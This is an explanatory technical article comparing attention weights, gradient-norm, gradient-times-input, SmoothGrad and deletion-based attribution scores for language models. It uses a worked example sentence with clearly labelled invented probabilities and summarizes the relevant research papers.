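# Gradient-norm and deletion scores for showing which words a language model relies on

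## What a per-word score is meant to show

A language model reads a text and gives every possible next word a probability. An attribution score measures how much one word of the text mattered to one of those probabilities. A gradient-norm score uses calculus to measure how strongly that probability responds to a tiny change at the word. A deletion score measures how much worse the prediction becomes when the word is removed. Both methods give one number per word, so it is easy to overlook that they measure different things.

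Developers use such lists for debugging. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a restaurant assistant that recommends quiche to a customer who cannot eat eggs. The scores for that recommendation are high on one of the worked examples in the prompt. The next line of that example contains a copying error that recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the line and runs the model again. Tenney and colleagues write that most of these scores do not causally predict what a model will do, and serve as heuristics for where to look.

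### From text to a probability

A model continues the unfinished sentence "The two keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A grammarian would point to the subject, "keys", and perhaps to "two", which also marks the plural. "Cabinet" is singular and closest to the verb, so it favors "is". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives the reverse case, "The key to the cabinets are", in which a high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model had followed the wrong noun.

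A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose each word here is one token, so the input has six tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the six embeddings through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to a running vector at every position. An attention block adds information from other positions, then a feedforward block processes each position separately and adds the result.

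After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, that of "cabinet", and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(are) = exp(logit of "are") / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

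Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "is" 0.15. (These figures are invented for illustration, like every probability given for this sentence.) Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the gap between the two words' logits is ln(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39. The loss on "are" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.60, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats.

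So "are" is four times as probable as "is", and the question is which of the six words brought that about.

### Attention weights and the dispute over them

The model already computes something that resembles a per-word score. Each attention block contains several attention heads. At the position of "cabinet", a head compares that position with itself and every earlier position, and produces attention weights that sum to 1. It then adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism that mixes information between tokens. A large weight on "keys" therefore looks like evidence that the model used "keys". Heatmaps from early translation systems often paired a word with its translation, which encouraged people to read weights as "where the model looks".

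One problem with that reading is the number of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers and 16,128 heads in total, so the running sentence has nearly 97,000 weights at the last position alone. Someone has to decide how to reduce them to six scores. One method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through from layer to layer, and according to Bau Lab its results agree better with gradient and deletion scores than raw weights do. But it assumes that layers mix their inputs linearly, which is only roughly true.

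A word can also receive a large attention weight but contribute little, because an attention head passes on the weight multiplied by a vector, and that vector may be close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, an earlier language model, on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. The separator markers that BERT's input format places after each paragraph received very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the markers contributed little. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so this cancelling mostly affects markers and punctuation. But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, while their weights showed no such pattern, so "the" and "to" could receive sizeable weights and still pass on very little.

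In current models, the first token often plays the same role as BERT's separator. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token received, on average, more than 0.8 of the attention weight in 78 percent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 46 percent of heads in the smallest model of the family. They also examined one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head is in effect switched off, because it puts its weight on the marker that opens the text, whose vector is the shortest of all. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short vectors at the first token.

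Whether a model has an attention sink also depends on how it is built. The models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), which have an extra gate on the output of each attention block, show no sink. A heatmap that shades "The" darkest in the running sentence may therefore reflect the architecture and have nothing to do with the choice between "are" and "is".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by changing the attention weights directly. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. It usually did not, and in their main recurrent model it stayed the same in 86 to 91 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset. Still, removing the largest weight changed the decision more often than removing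 a random one. In roughly 8 to 12 percent of cases, removing the largest weight changed the decision and removing a random one did not, while the reverse happened in 1 to 3 percent.

Serrano and Smith then erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. Ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights often flipped it with fewer erasures than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. In models without that mixing, the weight ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Serrano and Smith studied only the final attention layer of text classifiers, and they left out the multi-headed attention that today's language models use. Their numbers therefore don't carry over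 to today's models, but the effect of mixing probably does, since a modern model mixes information in every layer.

Mixing is a central reason Bastings and Filippova (2020) give for using attribution scores in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vector at "cabinet" may already hold information from "keys". Attribution scores typically cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output. They are also easy to compute, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova add that researchers have sometimes judged attention by comparing it with gradient scores, as Jain and Wallace did in 2019, and ask why they don't just use the gradient scores in the first place.

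Bastings and Filippova wrote a position paper, without new measurements, arguing against the use of attention to show a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Their argument seems right for that purpose. They accept that attention may be useful to other people for other ends, and they report the reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter, who hold that the negative results do not rule out attention as explanation and who propose tests for when it can serve as one. The argument does not settle which attribution score to use, and Bastings and Filippova decline to endorse one.

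### From token scores to word scores

Gradient methods return one score per token, but models split some words into several tokens, so the token scores have to be combined to score those words. Tenney and colleagues sum the token scores over a word, sentence or paragraph. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a word the maximum of its token scores, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences.

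The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "cabinet" into "cab" and "inet" and keeps "keys" whole, and that the scores (invented again) are 0.20 for each half and 0.30 for "keys":

| Rule | "cabinet" | "keys" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | "cabinet" |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.30 | "keys" |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | "keys" |

When scores cannot be negative, as with gradient norms, summing the scores of a word's pieces favours words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. Taking the maximum counts only the strongest piece, so it underrates a word whose evidence is spread over several. If scores can take either sign, two strong scores of opposite sign nearly cancel in a sum, while a maximum keeps one of them. Deletion avoids the problem if all the pieces of a word are removed together.

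It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared sum and maximum for whole examples inside a prompt and found the same overall trend with both. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments can look more important than their scores imply, though they report anecdotally that this was not a major issue in their own use. Neither observation is about single words that differ by one or two tokens, where a close ranking could easily flip, so a word score should be reported with the rule that produced it.

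### Faithfulness and the deletion-curve test

A score is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible to the extent that it looks sensible to a person. If a model predicted "are" from the word "two" alone, a faithful score would rank "two" highest, even though a person might find "keys" more plausible. The model doesn't have to be right for a score to be faithful. Serrano and Smith count an accurate account of a wrong decision as a good explanation, and such an account is useful to a developer looking for a bug.

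Nobody has a list of the words a model actually used, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In the deletion-curve test, they remove the top-ranked word, run the model on the remaining words and record the probability of the original output. They then remove the next word as well and repeat the measurement, continuing down the ranking. For the running example sentence, the curve would start at 0.60, the probability of "are" with all six words in place. If the ranking is faithful, the curve should drop early, because the first words removed are the ones the prediction depended on, and it should drop faster than a curve for words removed in random order.

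Serrano and Smith ran a similar test, but they erased items inside the network, at the attention layer, and counted how many erasures it took to flip the decision. As they note, a flip is probably too coarse a signal for language modelling, where almost any change might alter the top word among many thousands. Tracking the probability avoids that problem. Researchers disagree about whether removing words is a fair way to judge a score.

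### What makes a word important

Judging whether a score is faithful requires some idea of what it means for a model to use a word, and the methods differ on this. Gradient norms measure how sensitive the output is to a word, so "keys" is important if a slight change to its embedding changes the probability of "are" a lot. Deletion scores measure the effect of removing the word, so "keys" is important if the loss on "are" rises without it. Bastings and Filippova insist on distinguishing sensitivity from a word's actual effect on the prediction, since a model can be sensitive at a position even if the word there contributed little.

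Another view is that words can't be scored one at a time. Serrano and Smith suspected that so many decisions survived an erasure partly because the evidence was spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. "Two" and "keys" could overlap in the same way, since each marks the plural. If one is removed, the other may still be enough for the model to predict "are", so both appear unimportant when removed separately. On this view, a word's importance is its share in an effect that several words produce together, and finding that share requires testing the words in combination.

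## Importance as sensitivity, measured by gradient norms

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the sensitivity view of importance to images, treating the important pixels as those that need to change least to affect the model's output most. A word can't change slightly, because there is nothing between "keys" and "key", but the model works with the word's embedding, a list of numbers that can each go up or down a little. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each of those numbers. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) relates the gradient to the older concept of sensitivity analysis.

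### Computing the score

The computation starts with an ordinary forward pass, from the six tokens of the running sentence to the logits. The software keeps the intermediate results for later use.

A gradient describes how a single number responds, so the next step is to choose which number to explain. Here it is the logit of "are". It could also be the loss, or the gap between "are" and a foil such as "is", and the choice affects the scores.

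The backward pass applies the chain rule from that number back through the layers to the embeddings. Training uses the same procedure but also computes gradients for the model's weights, which an attribution score doesn't need. One backward pass gives each of the six tokens a gradient with as many entries as its embedding.

The last step reduces each gradient to one number. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) gives the reason: the separate dimensions of an embedding have no readable meaning, so it is hard to know what to make of a separate score for each. A norm measures the overall size of the gradient. If the gradient g at one token has entries g₁ to g_d, the two usual norms are:

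L1 norm: ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

L2 norm: ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the L1 norm, while *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 norm. The formula for the L2 norm in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* has no square root. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but it can change the ranking of words if a developer sums the scores of a word's pieces. The same paper also lists a plain sum of the entries as an option, but positive and negative entries cancel, so a token with a large gradient can score zero.

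### What the two norms measure

The L2 norm has an exact geometric meaning. Let x be the embedding of one token, q(x) the output with all other tokens held fixed, and δ a small change to x. To first order,

q(x + δ) ≈ q(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the dot product g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So if δ has length at most ε,

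g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂

The change δ = εg/‖g‖₂ points along the gradient, has length ε, and gives g·δ = ε‖g‖₂. So ε times the L2 norm of the gradient is the largest first-order change in output that any embedding change of length ε can cause. Liu and colleagues justify their scores with this proof.

The L1 norm gives the largest first-order change when each entry of the embedding may move by at most ε, independently of the others. Each term g_kδ_k is then at most ε|g_k|, and moving every entry by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign reaches all these limits at once, for a total change of ε‖g‖₁. The L2 norm corresponds to changes inside a ball around the embedding, and the L1 norm to changes inside a cube. In d dimensions, the cube's corners are √d times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so the L1 norm gives relatively more weight to tokens whose gradient is spread over many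 dimensions. Rotating the embedding space can also change the L1 norm but not the L2 norm. Since the individual dimensions have no readable meaning, the L2 norm seems the better default.

The choice between the L1 and L2 norms may matter little in practice. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained multilingual models to judge relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. They scored the words of English inputs and of their translations, matched words with their translations, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.568 when they averaged the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which gives the same ranking as the L1 norm, and 0.566 with the L2 norm. The two norms were therefore about equally consistent across translations,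 although they could still rank the words of a given sentence differently.

### An example with two-dimensional embeddings

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Suppose that they have two, and that three words of the running sentence have the following embeddings and gradients for the logit of "are" (all invented):

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
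| "two" | (1, 4) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "keys" | (1, 2) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "cabinet" | (−2, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The L2 norm ranks "keys" first, and the L1 norm ranks "cabinet" first. For example, with ε = 0.1, the best step of that length at "keys" is (0.1, 0), which raises the logit by 0.06. At "cabinet" it is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the logit by 0.018 + 0.032 = 0.05. But if each entry can move separately by up to 0.1, the best step at "cabinet" is (0.1, 0.1), which raises the logit by 0.07 but has length 0.14.

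These effects are small. If all the other logits stayed the same, raising the logit of "are" by 0.06 would increase its probability from 0.60 to about 0.61.

### What the score assumes

A developer usually wants to know what would happen if "keys" were missing, or if the word were "key". Both are large changes, but the gradient norm measures sensitivity to tiny ones. If "key" has the embedding (1, −1), going from "keys" to "key" is a change of (0, −3), thirty times as long as the step of 0.1. The gradient gives the output's exact rate of change only at the starting point, and the output may respond quite differently further along. If the output has levelled off around the starting point, a word with a large effect can have a gradient near zero.

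For the same swap, the dot product of the gradient at "keys", (0.6, 0), with the change (0, −3) is zero. So the first-order estimate is that replacing "keys" with "key" would leave the logit unchanged, even though "keys" has the highest L2 score of the three words. The norm treats all directions in embedding space equally and measures how fast the logit changes in the steepest one. Almost none of these directions leads to a word, since there are only as many directions from "keys" to other tokens as there are other tokens in the vocabulary. The steepest direction may therefore be one that no text could produce. A high score shows that the model is sensitive at that position, but not that another word there would have changed the prediction.

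The norm is also based on a step of the same length for every word, although that step is a bigger relative change to a short embedding than to a long one. In the example, the embedding of "two" is nearly twice as long as that of "keys".

Finally, a norm cannot be negative, so it does not distinguish evidence for "are" from evidence against it. Dropping the sign makes sense for some data, such as photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a positive gradient indicates the digit in pictures of white digits, but that the sign of a ball's gradient in a photograph depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background. They got clearer pictures for photographs by using absolute values. The sign of one entry in a word's gradient is even less meaningful to a reader. But the direction of the word's overall effect is useful to know, and a score of 0.5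 for "cabinet" does not show whether the word counts for or against "are". Yin and Neubig gave this as one reason for leaving gradient norms out of a study in which people used explanations to guess a model's output.

### From images to text

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They computed gradients for a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Each pixel has three color values, and they kept the largest of the three absolute gradients. Multiplied by ε, this value is the largest first-order change in the output when the absolute changes to the three color values can add up to at most ε, because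 the output changes most when the whole change goes to the color with the largest absolute gradient.

The researchers tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, although the network had never been trained on object locations. The error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge was 46.4 percent. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had 29.9 percent, and the researchers' own fully supervised entry from the year before had 50.0 percent. The gradients clearly carried information about where the object was. But maps score well on this test when they match a person's idea of the object, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

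Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the method to text. They trained a network to tell positive from negative film reviews, then used its gradients to pick out the most important sentences in each review. A separate, simpler classifier was given only those sentences. With at most a fifth of each review's sentences, it classified 82.8 percent of reviews correctly, compared with 83.0 percent using full reviews and 73.2 percent using sentences picked at random. The gradients therefore found sentences that indicated whether a review was positive or negative. The result doesn't show whether the network itself relied on those sentences, because a different model classified the extracts.

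Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) published the best-known early application to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to label its sentiment. For each word, they plotted the absolute value of the gradient in each of 60 embedding dimensions, without combining the values into one score. In "I hate the movie", all three networks had high values for "hate".

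They also trained a network to read a sentence and reproduce it. For this network they averaged the absolute values of the gradient over 1,000 dimensions, which gives the same ranking as the L1 norm. This is close to how the scores are used on language models, because the network predicts one word at a time and each prediction gets its own scores. When the network was about to produce "hate", the input around "hate" scored high. Later in the sentence, the input words scored lower and the words the network had already produced scored higher.

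Li and colleagues also found a case where the method failed. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of their three sentiment networks had high gradient values only in the second half. Yet it labelled the whole sentence very negative, and it confidently labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive on its own. The first half must have decided the outcome despite its low scores. They suggest that first derivatives are too rough an approximation when a model is highly nonlinear. The example shows that a word's gradient can be small when its effect is large, though one sentence and one weak network don't show how common such failures are.

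Yin and Neubig credit the gradient norm to Simonyan's group and Li's group, but neither used quite today's formula. Simonyan's group took a maximum, and Li's mostly left the dimensions separate.

### Gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe a simple modification, which is to multiply the gradient by the input. For a word, the score is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, g·x. Putting δ = −x into the first-order formula shows what this estimates:

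q(x) − q(0) ≈ g·x

The score estimates how much the output would drop if the word's embedding went to zero. In the example, "two" scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, "keys" scores 0.6, and "cabinet" scores −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Unlike the gradient norm, this score has a sign, which shows that "cabinet" counts against "are". The score also depends on the embedding's length, which is why "two" now ranks first. It uses the direction from the embedding to zero instead of the direction that would change the output most.

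Denil and colleagues reached the same product by another route. A model can represent a token as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary, holding a 1 at the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix of embeddings by this list picks out the right embedding. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is exactly g·x, so the score measures how the output responds to having slightly less of the word. (They used the absolute value, which drops the sign again.)

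Gradient times input depends even more on the assumption that small changes predict the effect of large ones, because the step to zero is as long as the embedding itself. Zero is also an arbitrary reference point, since an all-zero embedding does not represent a word. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Word embeddings are seldom exactly zero, so this extreme case rarely arises in text, but a word whose embedding has a small norm will still tend to score low, however the model uses it.

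The name "gradient times input" also covers two different scores. The dot product adds up the products of matching entries with their signs. Liu and colleagues, who use gradient times input as a baseline, take the L2 norm of those products, which can't be negative. In Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, the average correlation was 0.720 with the L2 norm of the products and only 0.059 with their mean, which is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions. A result for one version therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other. High consistency across translations doesn't prove that a score is faithful, though, since a score that only followed some fixed property of words could also be consistent.

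### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of images are often speckled, with high values at pixels that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply over very short distances, so its value at one exact point is partly an accident. To illustrate this, they moved an image along a path so short that the picture looked the same throughout and the network went on classifying it correctly. The gradient at a single pixel still changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the average:

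smoothed gradient = (1/n) × [g(x + noise₁) + … + g(x + noise_n)]

For text, the noise is added to the embeddings. Averaging the gradients before taking the norm lets fluctuations in opposite directions cancel. If the gradients for "keys" in two noisy copies are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3), their average is (0.6, 0), which has a norm of 0.6. Averaging the two norms instead would give 0.67, which still includes part of the noise.

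SmoothGrad addresses only the noise. It still uses small steps and, with a norm, still ignores sign. It also costs more: Smilkov and colleagues found little visible improvement beyond 50 samples, but 50 samples already mean 50 forward and 50 backward passes. (Integrated gradients, another averaging method, takes its samples on a path from an empty input to the real one.)

The original SmoothGrad paper offers only visual evidence for the method. SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than plain gradients in a sample of 200 images, but the paper acknowledges that there was no ground truth to measure them against. It also notes that the speckle in plain gradient maps might be faithful, meaning that the network does depend on scattered pixels. If so, smoothing would make the map more plausible but less accurate.

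*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise the method adds also pushes some images, as many as 12.6 percent in one experiment, outside the range of valid pixel values, and that these images introduce noise of their own. The problem is probably worse for text, because a noisy embedding almost never belongs to any token, whereas a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph.

### The case for gradient norms, and its limits

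The main advantage of a gradient norm is that it scores every word at once without altering the text. The model receives "The two keys to the cabinet" unchanged, so nobody has to choose a replacement for a missing word or worry that the model is reacting to a broken sentence. The changed inputs that the gradient describes aren't texts either, but they can be arbitrarily close to the real input.

Gradient norms are also quick to compute. Liu and colleagues timed a method related to the plain gradient norm on one short translation example, using a single graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds, for a total of about a tenth of a second, however many words need a score. Removing words one at a time takes a new forward pass for each, so at the same speed 50 words would take about 3.5 seconds, although batching would reduce this. The backward pass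 probably won't always be so much faster than the forward pass. A backward pass to the embeddings involves roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the forward timing may include some overhead. Even if the backward pass took twice as long as the forward pass, computing the gradient would still be faster than 50 separate runs.

This is a good reason for a developer with a long prompt and a model on their own machine to start with gradients. How far to trust them depends partly on the noise, and the evidence from images applies only partly to language models. Smilkov and colleagues blamed the fluctuations partly on ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero, and many current language models use smoother functions. A smooth function can still vary quickly, though. Gradients can also reflect the architecture, as attention weights do. In an example where the model continued a series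 of numbers, Liu and colleagues attributed high scores on early tokens to the attention sink.

A model's developer can also deliberately make its gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*.

The most practical limit is access. A backward pass needs the model's weights and enough memory to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass. A model's developers have both, and so does anyone with an open-weight model and suitable hardware. Companies that offer a model only through an online service normally return text and sometimes probabilities, but no gradients. People outside the company can still change the prompt and see how the output changes.

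## Importance as the effect of removal, measured by deletion

A word's importance can also mean how much worse the model's prediction would have been without it.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that measure importance by removal, for images and tabular data as well as text. They relate this idea to the way people judge a cause by imagining the same events without it, and to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one respect. Deleting a word allows such a comparison between the text with the word and the same text without it.

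### The score and its unit

The deletion score is the loss without the word minus the loss with it. If x is the full text, x₋ᵢ the text without word i, and y the output to explain, then

deletion score = loss(y | x₋ᵢ) − loss(y | x)

= −ln p(y | x₋ᵢ) + ln p(y | x)

= ln [ p(y | x) / p(y | x₋ᵢ) ]

So the score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. In the running sentence, suppose that "are" has a probability of 0.40 without "keys" and 0.63 without "cabinet" (both invented):

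| Word removed | Probability of "are" | Loss (nats) | Deletion score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.51 | |
| "keys" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| "cabinet" | 0.63 | 0.46 | −0.05 |

A score of 0.41 means that "are" is e^0.41, or about 1.5, times as probable with "keys" as without it. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses base-2 logarithms, which give the same quantity in bits (0.58 here). A fall from 0.006 to 0.004 would also score 0.41, because the ratio is the same. Someone who only wants to know whether the model's answer would change may prefer the plain difference in probability, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.002 in the second.

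Many outputs are longer than one token. Suppose the model continues with "are missing", and the probability of "missing" after "are" is 0.10 with "keys" in the text and 0.05 without it (invented again). By the chain rule, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(are missing | x) = p(are | x) × p(missing | x, are)

The probability of the output "are missing" is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 with "keys" and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the scores for the two output tokens can be added. "Keys" scores ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for "are" and ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 for "missing", a total of 1.10, which equals ln(0.06/0.02). The output is the same in both runs, so the second factor is always the probability of "missing" after "are", even if the model would have written "is" without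 "keys".

### Negative scores

A negative score means that the output becomes more probable when the word is gone. "Cabinet" scores −0.05 because it favors "is".

The score has no upper limit, since the probability without the word can be arbitrarily close to zero. But it can't fall below minus the original loss, here −0.51, because no removal can raise the probability of "are" above 1. If the model already gives its output a probability of 99 percent, the lowest possible score is −0.01, so the score can barely reflect evidence against a confident prediction. Oh and Schuler used a closely related score and found negative values much less often than positive ones. They saw no easily interpretable relationship between the words with negative values and the predicted word.

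Negative scores were more informative in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which established the method for text. The paper proposed erasing any part of a language network's representation, such as a word, a single entry of its embedding or a unit in a middle layer, and measuring the change in the loss. Zeiler and Fergus had already replaced parts of images with neutral values in 2014.

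In one experiment, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained three networks to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The networks were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains), and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions. They erased words from the test sentences, measured the effect on the correct label, and averaged each word's scores over all the examples that contained it. "Greatest" scored 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in the simple network. They concluded that the LSTMs, which were also more accurate, focus better on words that express sentiment.

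The researchers divided each change in loss by the original loss, so these scores are ratios, not nats. Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but the scores they report are positive when erasing a word raises the loss. The division inflates scores where the model was confident. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 nats scores 10, while a rise from 1 to 2 nats scores 1. The more accurate networks probably had smaller losses on many sentences, which may explain part of the gap.

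The lowest score in the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word removed 90 percent of the loss. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a positive review that told readers to skip work to see the film. The researchers used such cases to find out why the networks failed, for example on sentiment words in ironic or hypothetical sentences. Misleading words got negative scores because the researchers scored the correct label. If they had scored the model's own wrong answer, a misleading word would normally have got a positive score, since it made that answer more probable.

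### Ways to remove a word

Every way of removing a word from a text also changes something else, and the deletion score includes the effect of that change.

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it and close the gap. Deleting "keys" leaves "The two to the cabinet", which is an ungrammatical start to the sentence, and moves every later word one place. Deleting the last word, "cabinet", is worse. "The two keys to the" needs a noun next, so a real model would give "are" a probability close to zero, and "cabinet" would get a very high score just because some noun has to stand there. The invented probability of 0.63 is plausible only if something else fills that place.

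Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps its position filled. BERT has a mask token and is trained largely to predict masked words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, point out that models trained only to predict the next token have not been trained on masks, so a mask gives them an out-of-distribution input. Their own version of the deletion score replaces the token's embedding with zeros. This also keeps the other words in place, but an all-zero embedding doesn't represent a word either.

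Replacing the word with a plausible substitute gives the model a normal sentence. The score then depends on the substitute. "Key" in place of "keys" tests the effect of the plural, while "locks" keeps the plural and tests the rest of the meaning. To avoid relying on one choice, a researcher can average over all possible substitutes w, weighted by how probable each is in that place:

p(are | x₋ᵢ) = sum over w of p(w | x₋ᵢ) × p(are | x with w in place of word i)

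Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over plausible substitutes is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it can give a low score to a word the model relied on. After "The two", almost every plausible substitute for "keys" is also plural, so "are" would stay about as probable as before and "keys" would score close to zero, even if the model had relied on "keys" alone to predict a plural verb. The average measures what "keys" adds to what the other words already imply, which is not quite the same as what the model used. The method also needs many forward passes for each word and a second model to propose the substitutes.

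Other methods leave the text unchanged and intervene inside the network. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens the attention that other positions give to a token. An attention head first computes raw scores and then turns them into weights. AtMan multiplies the raw scores for the chosen token by 0.1, in every head of every layer, and records the rise in loss, averaged over the output's tokens. When "fries" followed "Ben likes to eat burgers and", "burgers" got the highest score. Deiseroth and colleagues weaken attention because blocking it completely did not give satisfactory results. However, multiplying by 0.1 reduces the token's weight only when the raw score is positive. A score of 3 falls to 0.3, but a score of −3 rises to −0.3, which increases the weight.

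Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on a question-answering dataset in which people had marked the answer in each passage. They measured how high each method ranked the marked words, on a scale where 100 is perfect. AtMan scored 73.7 and gradient times input scored 51.7. The next-best method, which combines gradients with attention weights, scored 72.7. Because the test measures agreement with human annotators, it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

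Value Zeroing, the method of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), is more selective than removing a word's embedding. An attention head computes its weights from two vectors per token, the query and the key, and then passes on a third, the value, in proportion to the weight. Removing the embedding changes all three, so the weights on every other word also shift. Value Zeroing sets only the value vector to zero and leaves the weights in that layer unchanged. It then uses cosine distance to measure how much the vector at another position changes. Each layer gets its own score, which is not expressed in terms of probability.

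The same paper tested Value Zeroing on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", after masking the verb. Value Zeroing gave more weight than attention-based scores did to the word that determines the verb's number. The paper also compared the scores, combined across layers, with the fall in the correct verb's probability when a word was blanked out of the input. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. These were the highest correlations in the comparison, but they are low for two methods that remove the same word. The results differ partly because one method measures a change in a vector and the other a change in probability. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies Value Zeroing to GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right.

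Neither AtMan nor Value Zeroing fully removes the last word of a text. The model predicts "are" from a running vector that starts as the embedding of the last word, "cabinet", and weakening attention or zeroing values leaves that embedding in place.

Some of the methods Covert and colleagues discuss train a separate model without the feature. This tests whether a model can learn the task without that feature, whereas finding out what a particular model used requires keeping its weights fixed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that one of the 50 entries in a widely used set of embeddings dominated the deletion scores on almost every task. When they removed that entry and retrained, accuracy at labelling parts of speech went from 91.2 to 91.5 percent, and another entry became dominant. The original network relied heavily on the entry, but a network could learn the task just as well without it.

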